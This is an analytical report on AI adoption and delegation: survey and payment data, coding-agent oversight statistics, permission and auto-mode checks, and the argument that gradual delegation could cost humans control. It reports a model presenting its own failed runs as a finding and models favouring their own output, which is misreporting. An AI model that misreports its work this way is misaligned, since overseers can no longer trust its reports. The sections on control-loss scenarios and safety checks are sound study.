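| Releases | 1.3 |

A release is a numbered version that people can install, so the 30% increase in releases is the closest of these figures to a gain in finished software. Even that may overstate the benefit to users. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 in the Apple and Chrome stores and increased modestly in Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, has not risen in any of the four marketplaces the study covers. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which.

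They attribute the shrinking effect to human bottlenecks. Someone has to review code, combine it with other changes and decide when to release it, and more code doesn't make those people faster. Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions and infinite if they are interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for AI's output and human effort. For a single stage in which both inputs carry equal weight, this gives

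output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. With both inputs at 1, output is 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to just 1.26. But if the firm also makes the human part of the work 50% more productive, output jumps to 1.80. The equal weights are invented, and the full model has several stages, but the example shows where the pressure falls. Once code is cheap, a firm gains far more from speeding up review than from writing still more code, and letting AI do the reviewing is an obvious way to speed it up. The company in the study by He and colleagues did exactly that.

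The 30% figure is based mostly on data from public projects and excludes software that companies write for internal use. Developers may also put more into each release, so the number of releases could understate the gain. Still, in both studies, writing code sped up much more than the work around it.

### Inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories should be among the heaviest users of AI, because they build and understand the tools and employ many programmers. Anthropic said in early November 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's new code, according to *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (Linford, 2026). The figure doesn't show how much people directed or checked the work.

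According to Google DeepMind figures that Decrypt reported in October 2026, AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. "Steer" could mean anything from a one-line correction to an afternoon of close direction, and people may still have reviewed the remaining 12% or so. Decrypt also reported no significant speed-up in the laboratory's AI progress.

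Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published at the end of November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements can both be true if AI contributes a lot to each new model while people still direct most of the work. But it is hard to see how AI could be a major factor without speeding up progress at all, unless the effect is very recent or the laboratory would otherwise have slowed down. The October figures are better evidence about supervision because they are counts of code changes rather than an overall impression.

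OpenAI's comparable statement concerns ability more than use. The newsletter Latent Space reported that when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called the model the automated AI research intern he had wanted. An intern can do a lot of work, but someone else normally chooses the project and checks the results.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of times the company's staff intervened per session with its coding agent, Claude Code, fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Staff may therefore have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes, rather than because they paid less attention.

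### Why heavy users still check the work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, from October 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

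*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the task requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, a mistake that only someone who understood the experiment would have caught.

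Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. If that tendency extends to code, companies that let AI review AI-written changes may get overly favorable reviews.

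An employer can use such models all day without trusting them. Suppose a researcher needs eight hours to write a report, or three if she starts from an AI draft and corrects it. She would use AI for every report and still check every page. She would be a heavy user by the measures in most surveys, even though she would not have delegated any of the reports to AI.

Checking becomes less worthwhile as the drafts improve. If 95 of every 100 drafts are acceptable and each takes an hour to check, she spends 100 hours finding five bad drafts, or 20 hours for each. An employer could easily decide that this is too much, even if one of the five would do serious damage. Epoch has already reached this point with basic chart-making. It dropped the task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and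 colleagues expect more tasks to follow as models reach the standard. On this account, supervision continues while the output is unreliable and can then end quickly, one task at a time, rather than declining steadily as AI use grows.

AI apparently still needs human supervision when it does AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "no", based on early evidence from another Epoch test.

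### How long coding agents run alone

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works after a user's instruction before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In early 2026 the median was about 45 seconds and had barely changed in months. But the length that only one run in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. More capable models have come out since, so the longest runs may well be longer now.

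An agent's running time is a poor measure of delegation. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and a harder job takes longer even under close supervision. A developer who reads every line after a 45-minute run keeps more control than one who accepts 45 seconds of work unread. Running times also can't be compared with estimates of the length of task an agent can complete, because those estimates usually measure how long the task would take a person.

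Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. That is plausible, although interruptions capture only the problems that users noticed. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow or doing too much.

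In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to have some human involvement, and just 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude judged each action on its own, without seeing the rest of the customer's system, so these figures are rough. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where developers can often undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version. A mistaken payment or message to a customer is harder to reverse.

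### When approval becomes a habit

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked users for permission before running a command. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were inattentive. But the difference suggests that they paid more attention to the agent's plans than to the individual steps.

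Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers who didn't know its purpose. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode, in which an AI system decides whether each action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

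The published counts also show how little the two safeguards would gain from being combined. People refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped

(937 + 6) / 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code would probably do better. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests might pay more attention than one who saw fifty. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. The programmer Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but wants more independent confirmation of its safety and points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

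Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Its own staff had already switched. Two employees told Willison that "almost every single person uses auto mode" at the company. In one case the check stopped Claude from shutting down hundreds of processors that were training AI models. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions got past the check inside the company.

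Measured by the number of automatically approved sessions, delegation will jump after August. Some of the jump will be real, since people who used to approve commands no longer see most of them. But 25% of interactive sessions already started with permission requests switched off, and for those users auto mode adds a check. Many of the other users were approving commands they had hardly read, so an AI system was already making decisions that the software recorded as human.

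## How fast AI is spreading when the sources are compared

A source that gets the level of AI use wrong can still measure growth well if its bias stays the same. For example, a survey that misses a third of users every time will show roughly the right trend. The table lists the newest figure from each kind of source, and the bias column shows whether that figure is probably too high or too low as a rate for the whole US economy.

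| Source | What it counts | Latest figure | Main bias | What it shows about depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau business survey | Firms using AI, each counted once | 25.0% (November 2026) | Probably too low, because respondents don't know of every use | Business functions and replaced tasks, but only in two supplements |
| Executive surveys | Workers whose employer uses any AI | 78% (November 2025) | Too high as a rate of personal use | Executives' own hours, effects on jobs |
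| Worker surveys | Workers using generative AI for their job | 40.5% (August 2026) | Slightly too high, because respondents come from online panels | Hours, days and tasks, but not systems that run without the worker |
| Payment records | Ramp customers paying for AI in a month | 56.8% (October 2026) | Too high, because the customers adopt early | Spending per employee |
| Usage logs | Working-age people using AI at least 90 minutes a month (Microsoft) | About 31% | Too low for occasional use | Amount and type of use, mostly for one provider's customers |
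| Employment records | Jobs and pay, not AI use | 19% shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs (June 2026) | Too high as an effect of AI | Only its consequences |
| Job advertisements | Advertisements mentioning AI | 5.4% on Indeed (April 2026) | Too low, because most users never advertise for AI skills | Almost nothing |
| Software records | Code changes that no person reviewed | 32% at one company (April 2026) | Too high, because software is far ahead | Who checks the work |

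Some well-known surveys give even higher rates. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function. But as Benaich points out, 36% of them worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion, and respondents at a company that size can answer yes even if only one department uses AI. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees from February 2026. The figure of one half includes people who used AI only occasionally over a year, while 28% used it daily or weekly.

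### Growth on a common scale

Log-odds put a rise from 4% to 10% and one from 44% to 56% on the same scale. For the Census Bureau's question about "any business function", the series in Kent Applied gives

ln(0.246 / 0.754) − ln(0.173 / 0.827) ≈ 0.44

The readings are 322 days apart, so the pace is 0.44 × 365 / 322 ≈ 0.50 per year. The table shows the pace for the other series, calculated the same way.

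| Series | First reading | Last reading | Pace (log-odds per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old wording | 3.7% (September 2023) | 10% (September 2025) | 0.53 |
| Census Bureau, new wording | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) | 0.50 |
| Ramp customers | 43.8% (September 2025) | 55.9% (September 2026) | 0.49 |
| Workers, one year | 31.0% (November 2024) | 40.7% (November 2025) | 0.42 |
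| Workers, two years | 33.3% (August 2024) | 40.5% (August 2026) | 0.16 |

The business series nearly agree, although their levels run from 4% to 56%. At a pace of 0.5, the number of users per non-user grows by about 65% a year. (Both Ramp readings follow its revised method. Starting from the 46.6% it originally published for December 2025 gives 0.50.)

When two groups adopt at the same pace, the gap between them can be expressed in years. In September 2026, the log-odds were 0.24 for Ramp's customers and −1.16 for US firms in general:

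(0.24 + 1.16) / 0.5 ≈ 2.8 years

If other firms follow the same path, they will reach 56% around the middle of 2029.

The agreement is partly luck. Two of the three business rows come from the same survey, and each pace averages over periods of slower and faster growth, so a researcher with data from only one period could have reported a stall or a boom. The Census Bureau's rate grew at 0.32 per year from November 2025 to early May 2026, then at 0.71 until October. Ramp's index was flat in November 2025, then rose in December at a pace equivalent to 0.77 per year.

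The pace also differs widely between firms. Allen reports that the rate in finance under the old wording rose by 9.3 points, or 127%, in the year to September 2025. That implies a rise from about 7.3% to 16.6%, a pace of 0.93. AI is also spreading faster among large firms. In Willison's chart, the average for firms with at least 250 workers rose from about 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% in October, a pace of about 0.7, compared with 0.48 for the same kind of average across all firms. The FRED Blog also finds, using Ramp's data, that AI is spreading fastest at medium-sized and large companies. Since the largest firms employ more than half of private-sector workers, the share of people whose employer uses AI is probably growing faster than the share of firms that use it.

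### The drop among workers in August 2026

Until this summer, the worker series fitted the others fairly well. The rate rose every quarter from 31.0% in November 2024 to 45.2% in May 2026, a pace of 0.41, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* by Bick, Blandin and Deming. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey, shows that it then fell to 40.5% in August, back to its level nine months earlier.

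Chance alone probably didn't cause the drop. If about 3,500 of the roughly 5,000 respondents in each round had jobs, the standard error of the change was

√(0.452 × 0.548 / 3,500 + 0.405 × 0.595 / 3,500) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points

The drop was about four times that. Weighting makes the true error larger, but probably not large enough to explain the drop. Summer vacations are a weak explanation too, because the rate rose between May and August of 2025. Workers may also stop noticing AI once their employer builds it into other software, but that would lower the rate gradually.

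The other measures showed no similar fall. The Census Bureau's and Ramp's rates both rose over the summer. In August, 60.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for any purpose. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reported 39% two years earlier, so total use grew at 0.44 per year. An unusual sample therefore seems the most likely explanation for the fall, but some light users may really have stopped. The number of users fell by a tenth between May and August, while the share of working time that respondents said AI saved them fell only from 2.2% to 2.1%, as one would expect if the people who stopped had been saving little time. Until further survey rounds settle the matter, the growth rate among workers could be anywhere from 0.16 to about 0.4 per year.

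### When half of firms will use AI

From 24.6% in October 2026, a steady pace of 0.50 would take the Census Bureau's rate past 50% at the end of 2028. This projection assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI. With a ceiling of 60%, the calculation compares users with the firms that have yet to adopt but eventually will:

ln(0.246 / 0.354) − ln(0.173 / 0.427) ≈ 0.54

That makes the pace 0.61 per year, but growth slows sooner.

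| Ceiling (%) | Pace (log-odds per year) | Firms using AI at the end of 2028 (%) | Passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 50 | End of 2028 |
| 60 | 0.61 | 44 | End of 2029 |
| 40 | 0.84 | 37 | Never |

All three curves pass exactly through the same two readings. The acceleration since May is some evidence against the 40% ceiling, because with that ceiling growth should have started to slow once the rate passed 20%. It doesn't show whether the ceiling is 60% or 100%.

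The date when half of firms will have adopted AI depends as much on the pace of adoption as on the ceiling. If every firm eventually adopts, adoption would reach 50% in the spring of 2030 at the slow pace of last winter and spring, or in the spring of 2028 at the faster pace since May. The end of 2028 is therefore a middle estimate in a range about two years wide, even before allowing for a lower ceiling.

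The projection also assumes that samples and methods stay the same, although the Census Bureau replaced its sample in July 2026. The Bureau's switch to "Super Intelligence" in October provides a small test of the curve, which projected 25.3% for November 1. The survey result was 25.0%.

A source's definition of adoption can also bias its figures toward growth. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a firm as an adopter if it has ever paid for AI, so firms that cancel stay in the total. It also counts current users separately, and that number can fall when firms cancel.

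According to TechInformed, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' expected AI use with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, and it grew by 14%. By late 2025 the forecasts were much closer. Just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI, and just over 21% were. This supports forecasts six months ahead, but not more than two years ahead.

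### Personal computers, the internet and electric motors

Comparisons with earlier technologies depend heavily on the start date chosen for each one. Bick, Blandin and Deming count from each technology's first mass-market product. A natural choice for personal computers (PCs) is the IBM PC, released in August 1981, and for generative AI it is ChatGPT, released in November 2022. In their data from late 2024, generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC had, and its overall use had grown faster than that of either the PC or the internet.

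According to the current version of the tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time PCs took. The 44% must come from earlier in 2026, since the August rate was lower. ChatGPT was then a little over three years old, so PCs would have taken about ten years to reach the same share, until roughly 1991.

Much of the change from "as fast" to "three times as fast" in about a year and a half comes from how slowly PCs spread after their first few years. *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger, 1993) found that 24.6% of US workers used a computer at work in 1984 and 37.4% in 1989. That gain of about 13 points took five years, so a technology that gained as much in a little over a year would pull far ahead.

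Measuring adoption in log-odds avoids the choice of starting date, because it compares speeds at similar levels of adoption. Krueger's figures imply that the log-odds of using a computer at work rose by 0.12 per year. Generative AI spread among workers more than three times as fast as that in the year to November 2025, but only slightly faster than that over the two years to August 2026. The claim that AI is spreading at work much faster than the computer did therefore depends on whether the August figure is accurate.

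Measuring each technology's spread from a product launch also makes AI look faster. An office that wanted a PC in 1981 had to buy an expensive machine, and internet users in the 1990s needed a computer and a connection. Chatbots arrived when most office workers had both, and the basic versions were free. AI's early speed is partly due to the decades over which computers and the internet had already spread.

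AI's spread could also be measured from an earlier date, since firms were using machine vision and voice recognition long before ChatGPT. The employment-weighted adoption rate rose from just over 18% in the 2018 survey that McElheran analyzed to 32% in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. This is a pace of only about 0.1 per year, even though the later survey covered a much wider range of uses.

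The best-known figures on electrification, the usual example of slow diffusion, measure how heavily factories relied on electric power. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and about half some two decades later. The share of factories with at least one electric motor would have been higher. A fair comparison for AI would therefore use the share of work done with it rather than the share of firms that have it.

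Generative AI assisted 5.3% of US working hours in August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. Electric motors were still below that share about 17 years after Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. AI has had a much faster start by this comparison, but an "assisted" hour may include only a few questions to a chatbot, whereas a motor powered its machine all day.

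After 1900, the motors' share grew at about 0.15 per year. The share of working hours assisted by AI would reach half in the mid-2040s if it grew at that pace, and in 2032 if it grew at the pace at which firms are adopting AI.

### Deeper use among existing users

Neither pace is based on data about depth of use, because there is no long series for the share of working hours in which people use AI. In late 2024, Bick and colleagues could only place the share for generative AI between 1% and 5%. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports 6.3% for May 2026. The share then fell to the August figure. Since 45.2% of workers used generative AI in May, the average user spent about 14% of their hours with it (6.3 / 45.2), or five and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

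The series on time saved is better. It rose from 1.41% of all working hours in late 2024 to 2.17% in the spring of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming. Dividing by the share of workers using generative AI gives the saving per user, if users work average hours:

late 2024: 1.41 / 31.0 ≈ 4.5% of a user's hours

spring 2026: 2.17 / 45.2 ≈ 4.8%

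Nearly all of the growth therefore came from new users, not from larger savings per user. (In log-odds, time saved grew at 0.29 and adoption at 0.41, which makes it look as if savings per user shrank. The same percentage increase produces a smaller change in log-odds near zero than near 50%.)

Existing users may still be using AI much more than before. People who start late probably use AI less, so they pull the average down. The highest range in the survey question is also "more than 4 additional hours", so someone who went from saving five hours a week to saving fifteen would give the same answer both times.

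The data are very noisy for smaller groups. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that the share of work hours assisted by AI in science occupations went from 3.9% in the spring of 2025 to 3.2%, 6.1%, 12.7% and then 10.1% a year later. Scientists' use of AI has probably risen, but these figures don't establish by how much.

AI's share of Ramp customers' non-payroll spending fell from 5.96% in August 2026 to 5.77% in September, while the adoption rate rose. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* describes AI spending as "failing to proliferate" outside technology, finance and technical services. Prices are falling, however, so use may still be growing there.

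Among firms where AI had taken over tasks, the share reporting that it had taken over more than a small number of them rose from about 15% to 29% between the Census Bureau's two supplements. This pace of roughly 0.4 is close to the pace of adoption, though the comparison is rough.

The data on delegation are the weakest. At the software company whose engineers were ordered to double their output, the share of code changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% in a little over a year, a pace of about 1.1. That is more than twice the pace at which firms are adopting AI. This is a single company in an unusually advanced field, but its experience is a reason not to assume that delegation must lag behind adoption.

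Stevens reached the opposite conclusion from the days of the week on which Ramp's customers use AI, but that measure is doubtful. Suppose AI working around the clock does a seventh (14.3%) of its work on Sundays, and AI directed by people does 6.5%. Sunday's share of 9.8% in late 2025 would then mean that autonomous systems accounted for

(9.8 − 6.5) / (14.3 − 6.5) ≈ 42%

of all use. By the third quarter of 2026, with Sunday's share at 6.3%, they would have accounted for none. Businesses can't plausibly have given up that much automation within a year. The Sunday share must partly reflect something else, such as the weekend habits of the engineers who used AI most in 2025.

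### "Fast" and "slow" usually describe different things

Most claims that AI is spreading fast are about adoption. Ramp's "rapid, substantial uptake", the tracker's comparison with PCs and McKinsey's nine-in-ten figure are all based on how many people or organizations use AI at all. These claims are mostly right about the direction, and the business series support a pace of about 0.5.

Most claims that AI is spreading slowly are about depth, such as Yotzov and colleagues' finding that executives use AI for an hour and a half a week, and Stevens's conclusion that people still direct most AI use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay's forecast that the spread will take decades also depends mainly on how long organizations take to change the way they work. Bick and colleagues' phrase "widespread but shallow" fits both the fast and the slow claims, which often don't conflict. The plumbing-parts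 wholesaler could buy chatbots for its staff in one afternoon and still take five years to let software run its purchasing.

Some claims don't fit this division. Reports that American firms were far behind their own workers in using AI, or that large companies were giving up on it, were about adoption and relied on the Census Bureau's old wording. OpenAI's reports that leading firms are pulling away are about depth, which they describe as growing very quickly, but only among customers who already use AI heavily.

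### Three measurements that would help most

A regular survey of the same firms about what they delegate to AI would fill the largest gap in the data. It could cover which decisions AI makes without a person approving each result, and up to what amount of money. For example, it would record a wholesaler raising its limit for automatic payments from $5,000 to $50,000.

Researchers could also follow the same workers over time and record, without an upper limit, how many hours they use AI and how many hours it saves them. This would distinguish increased use by experienced users from the arrival of new ones. It would also show whether the August drop happened because people stopped using AI or because the survey reached different people.

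Finally, the Census Bureau could link its survey answers to the same firms' payments and payrolls. Kharazian joined payment and workforce records for more than 21,000 firms and found that employment grew by 10% at those that adopted AI. But these firms are all Ramp customers, and firms that are already about to grow may buy more AI. With a representative sample, the Bureau could count how many firms that answer "no" are paying for AI and how many that answer "yes" have bought none.

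## The argument that ordinary adoption could cost humans control

Delegation is the part of AI use that matters most for whether people stay in charge of their institutions, and it is also the hardest to measure. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if AI improves only gradually, companies, governments and individuals could permanently lose control by handing over work and decisions to AI for ordinary reasons such as cost and convenience. Some steps in the argument hold however fast AI spreads, while others depend on whether adoption outpaces slower processes such as legislation or training.

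### Why institutions serve people

The economy, the state and culture give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People influence these institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have a less visible influence because institutions have always depended on people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter more.

A company that needs workers has to pay them. The workers spend their wages on things they want, so other companies produce those things. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has reasons to educate its citizens and avoid provoking a revolt, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. An ideology that ruins the communities that believe in it tends to disappear with them.

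Rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources rather than taxes, provide some evidence for this. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such states depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a government's need for its citizens is not the only thing that keeps it responsive.

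AI could remove companies' and governments' need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't do. AI might eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, including the jobs that displaced workers would have moved to. Most income would then no longer go to workers, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies, and automated systems could replace many police officers and soldiers. AI would also make organizations more effective at acting on harmful incentives they already have. For example, a media company that earns money by holding people's attention would get better at holding it.

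These steps hold at any speed. A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, whether the change took five years or fifty. However, the steps depend on AI becoming able to replace people in almost every role, and none of the models that Epoch AI tested in November could do its employees' work to the required standard.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably, perhaps on investments or a state income, but have little say in what the economy produces. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Rising wages would not rule out either outcome. In a simplified model in the paper, wages grow while AI automates part of the work, then collapse before it has automated everything.

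### Where speed enters

Competition is the main reason firms would hand decisions to AI even if their owners preferred not to. If AI makes better and faster choices about investments and suppliers, a firm that insists on human approval has higher costs and reacts more slowly. An AI-run firm can also expand faster, because copying an AI system takes only computing power, while training a person takes years. This pressure exists at any speed of adoption, but a firm has less time to respond when its competitors adopt quickly. If one wholesaler automates its purchasing, the others can wait a few years to see what goes wrong, but if most of them automate within a year, the rest may have to follow before the problems are known.

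Whether regulation can keep up depends more directly on speed. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to spread faster than governments can write rules for it. They also point out that employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety and minimum-wage rules for people but not for AI. This cost difference favors AI at any speed, but slower adoption would give legislators more time to correct it.

The speed people expect matters too, because they train for jobs they think will exist. A student choosing an accounting degree has to guess how much of an accountant's work AI will do over the next forty years. If enough students decide against the degree and firms stop training juniors, accountants become scarce, which gives firms a reason to buy AI even if the forecast was too pessimistic about accounting jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do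 the work. If they are right, those cuts would be an early example of expectations having this effect.

Changes in the economy, politics and culture can also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby for favorable laws and shape public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Speed matters because elections and court cases don't get faster when these changes do. Voters can reverse a law they dislike at the next election, but only if the companies behind it haven't gained too much influence by then. People also need years to learn to recognize new forms of manipulation, as they did with spam and online propaganda, and AI could produce new forms faster than they can learn.

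Some remedies could backfire however fast AI spreads. If the state taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, this would make up for lost wages, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such a policy moves the problem from the economy to politics.

They don't give a timetable, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In 2024 he saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand over control to AI after human-level systems were developed, and die out as a result. He thought this would most likely start between 2030 and 2040 and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050, so "gradual" can mean a decade or two.

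### One firm, from drafting to dependence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a shorter version of the argument, without culture and taxation. It describes how companies and armed forces could come to depend on AI through a series of sensible decisions. In this scenario, AI first writes emails and does administrative work, then runs projects and departments, and eventually manages supply chains too complex for any person. Each step speeds up business, so firms need more AI to keep up. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and that loss depends more on the passage of time than on the speed of adoption.

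Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to the power grid, which nobody can shut down without causing enormous harm. But people who depend on electricity still decide what to use it for, so dependence on AI becomes a loss of control only when AI also makes the decisions.

The plumbing-parts wholesaler could reach that point gradually. Its AI system already approves invoices under $5,000. Because it makes few mistakes, the owner raises the limit to $50,000, then lets the system choose suppliers, set prices and decide which customers get credit. When the employees who did this work leave, she doesn't replace them. A few years later, the suppliers' own AI systems change their prices many times a day, too often for a person to respond.

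Suppose the firm makes a profit of $1.2 million a year. In the beginning, going back to human approval would have meant hiring two clerks at $60,000 each, or a tenth of the profit. Now it would take 25 people:

25 × $60,000 = $1.5 million

The firm would lose $300,000 a year. The owner can still switch the system off, but she can't afford to leave it off while her competitors keep using theirs. If a law required all of them to switch theirs off, they could all raise their prices to cover the cost, so an industry may be able to reverse a change that no single firm can reverse alone.

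| Stage | What happens at the wholesaler | Observable sign | Where it shows up now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A clerk writes emails with a chatbot | Staff using AI, and for how many hours | Worker surveys, providers' logs |
| Deciding | The system approves payments and chooses suppliers | Share of spending that no person approved, and how often staff overrule the system | The firm's own software |
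| Depending | Nobody replaces the staff who knew the work | Number of employees who could still do it by hand | Payrolls show who left, but not what they knew |
| Unable to go back | Working without the system costs more than the profit | Cost of running the firm for a week without it | Nowhere, unless the firm tries |

Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures for the whole economy, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. Drafting by AI is already common. The best public evidence on AI making decisions comes from software development, where some code now reaches the product without human review. Signs of the last two stages would be fairly easy to collect, since a firm could practice working without its AI systems, as many already hold fire drills.

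The owner would still own the wholesaler and collect its profits, so one could argue that AI will concentrate power in the hands of owners instead of taking it from humanity as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues reply that ownership may not preserve power when the economy changes quickly. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost influence to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its wealth. The aristocrats lost out to other people, however, so the example doesn't show that owners would lose control to AI. The wholesaler's owner still might, because if she can't judge or replace the system's decisions, she has little power to direct her firm, even though she can sell it.

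### Labor's share of income

Kulveit and colleagues cite two US figures to show how much the economy depends on people. Consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and labor's share of GDP has been "remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century". Recent data seem to contradict the claim about labor. Employees' pay and benefits made up only 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year is on course to be the first below half since 1929.

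Much of the gap between 60% and 49.6% exists because the 60% includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work, while the 49.6% covers only employees. If a plumber leaves his employer and starts a business, his earnings drop out of the narrower measure even though he does the same work for the same money.

The choice of total matters less in this case. Gross domestic income, which is what everyone earns, in principle equals GDP, which is what the economy produces, so Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) could describe the new figure as a share of GDP. National income is smaller because it leaves out the wear on buildings and machines, so the same pay is a larger share of it.

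| What counts as labor income | Divided by | Earlier share (%) | Latest share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay, plus an estimate for the self-employed | GDP | 62.8 (1950) | About 60, in the paper |
| Employees' pay and benefits | Gross domestic income | 58 (1980) | 49.6 (third quarter of 2026) |
| Pay in private business, plus an estimate for the self-employed | Output of nonfarm businesses | 63.9 (early 2000) | 52.8 (second quarter of 2026) |
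| Employees' pay and benefits | National income | – | 54.7 (second quarter of 2026) |

Labor's share has fallen even when measured consistently, so definitions don't explain the whole difference. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that employees received 58% of gross domestic income in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025. According to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, the business measure in the table was 63.9% in early 2000 and later fell to its lowest level since 1947. That measure includes the self-employed, so a shift to self-employment can't explain the fall. The series that Kulveit and colleagues cite begins in 1950, according to FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, so it can't by itself support a claim about a century.

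AI can't have caused most of the decline in labor's share of income. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis, in an abstract included in *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (Jayakumar, 2026), found that in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, labor's share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Audoly, Guerin and colleagues, 2026) found that the fall since the pandemic resembles earlier ones in how it follows the business cycle and how much of it comes from reallocation.

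Some of the missing labor income may simply be counted as profit now. econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* describes research by Zidar and Zwick, who attribute about a third of the decline to business owners, such as doctors and consultants, who take their earnings as profit for tax reasons. According to Axios, company profits rose by 4.5 percentage points of gross domestic income between 1980 and 2025, while labor's share fell by 6.6. Part of the difference went to housing. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers Declining Share of Income* notes that total income includes the rent homeowners would earn by renting out their own homes. Rental income grew by 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, compared with 68% for wages and salaries.

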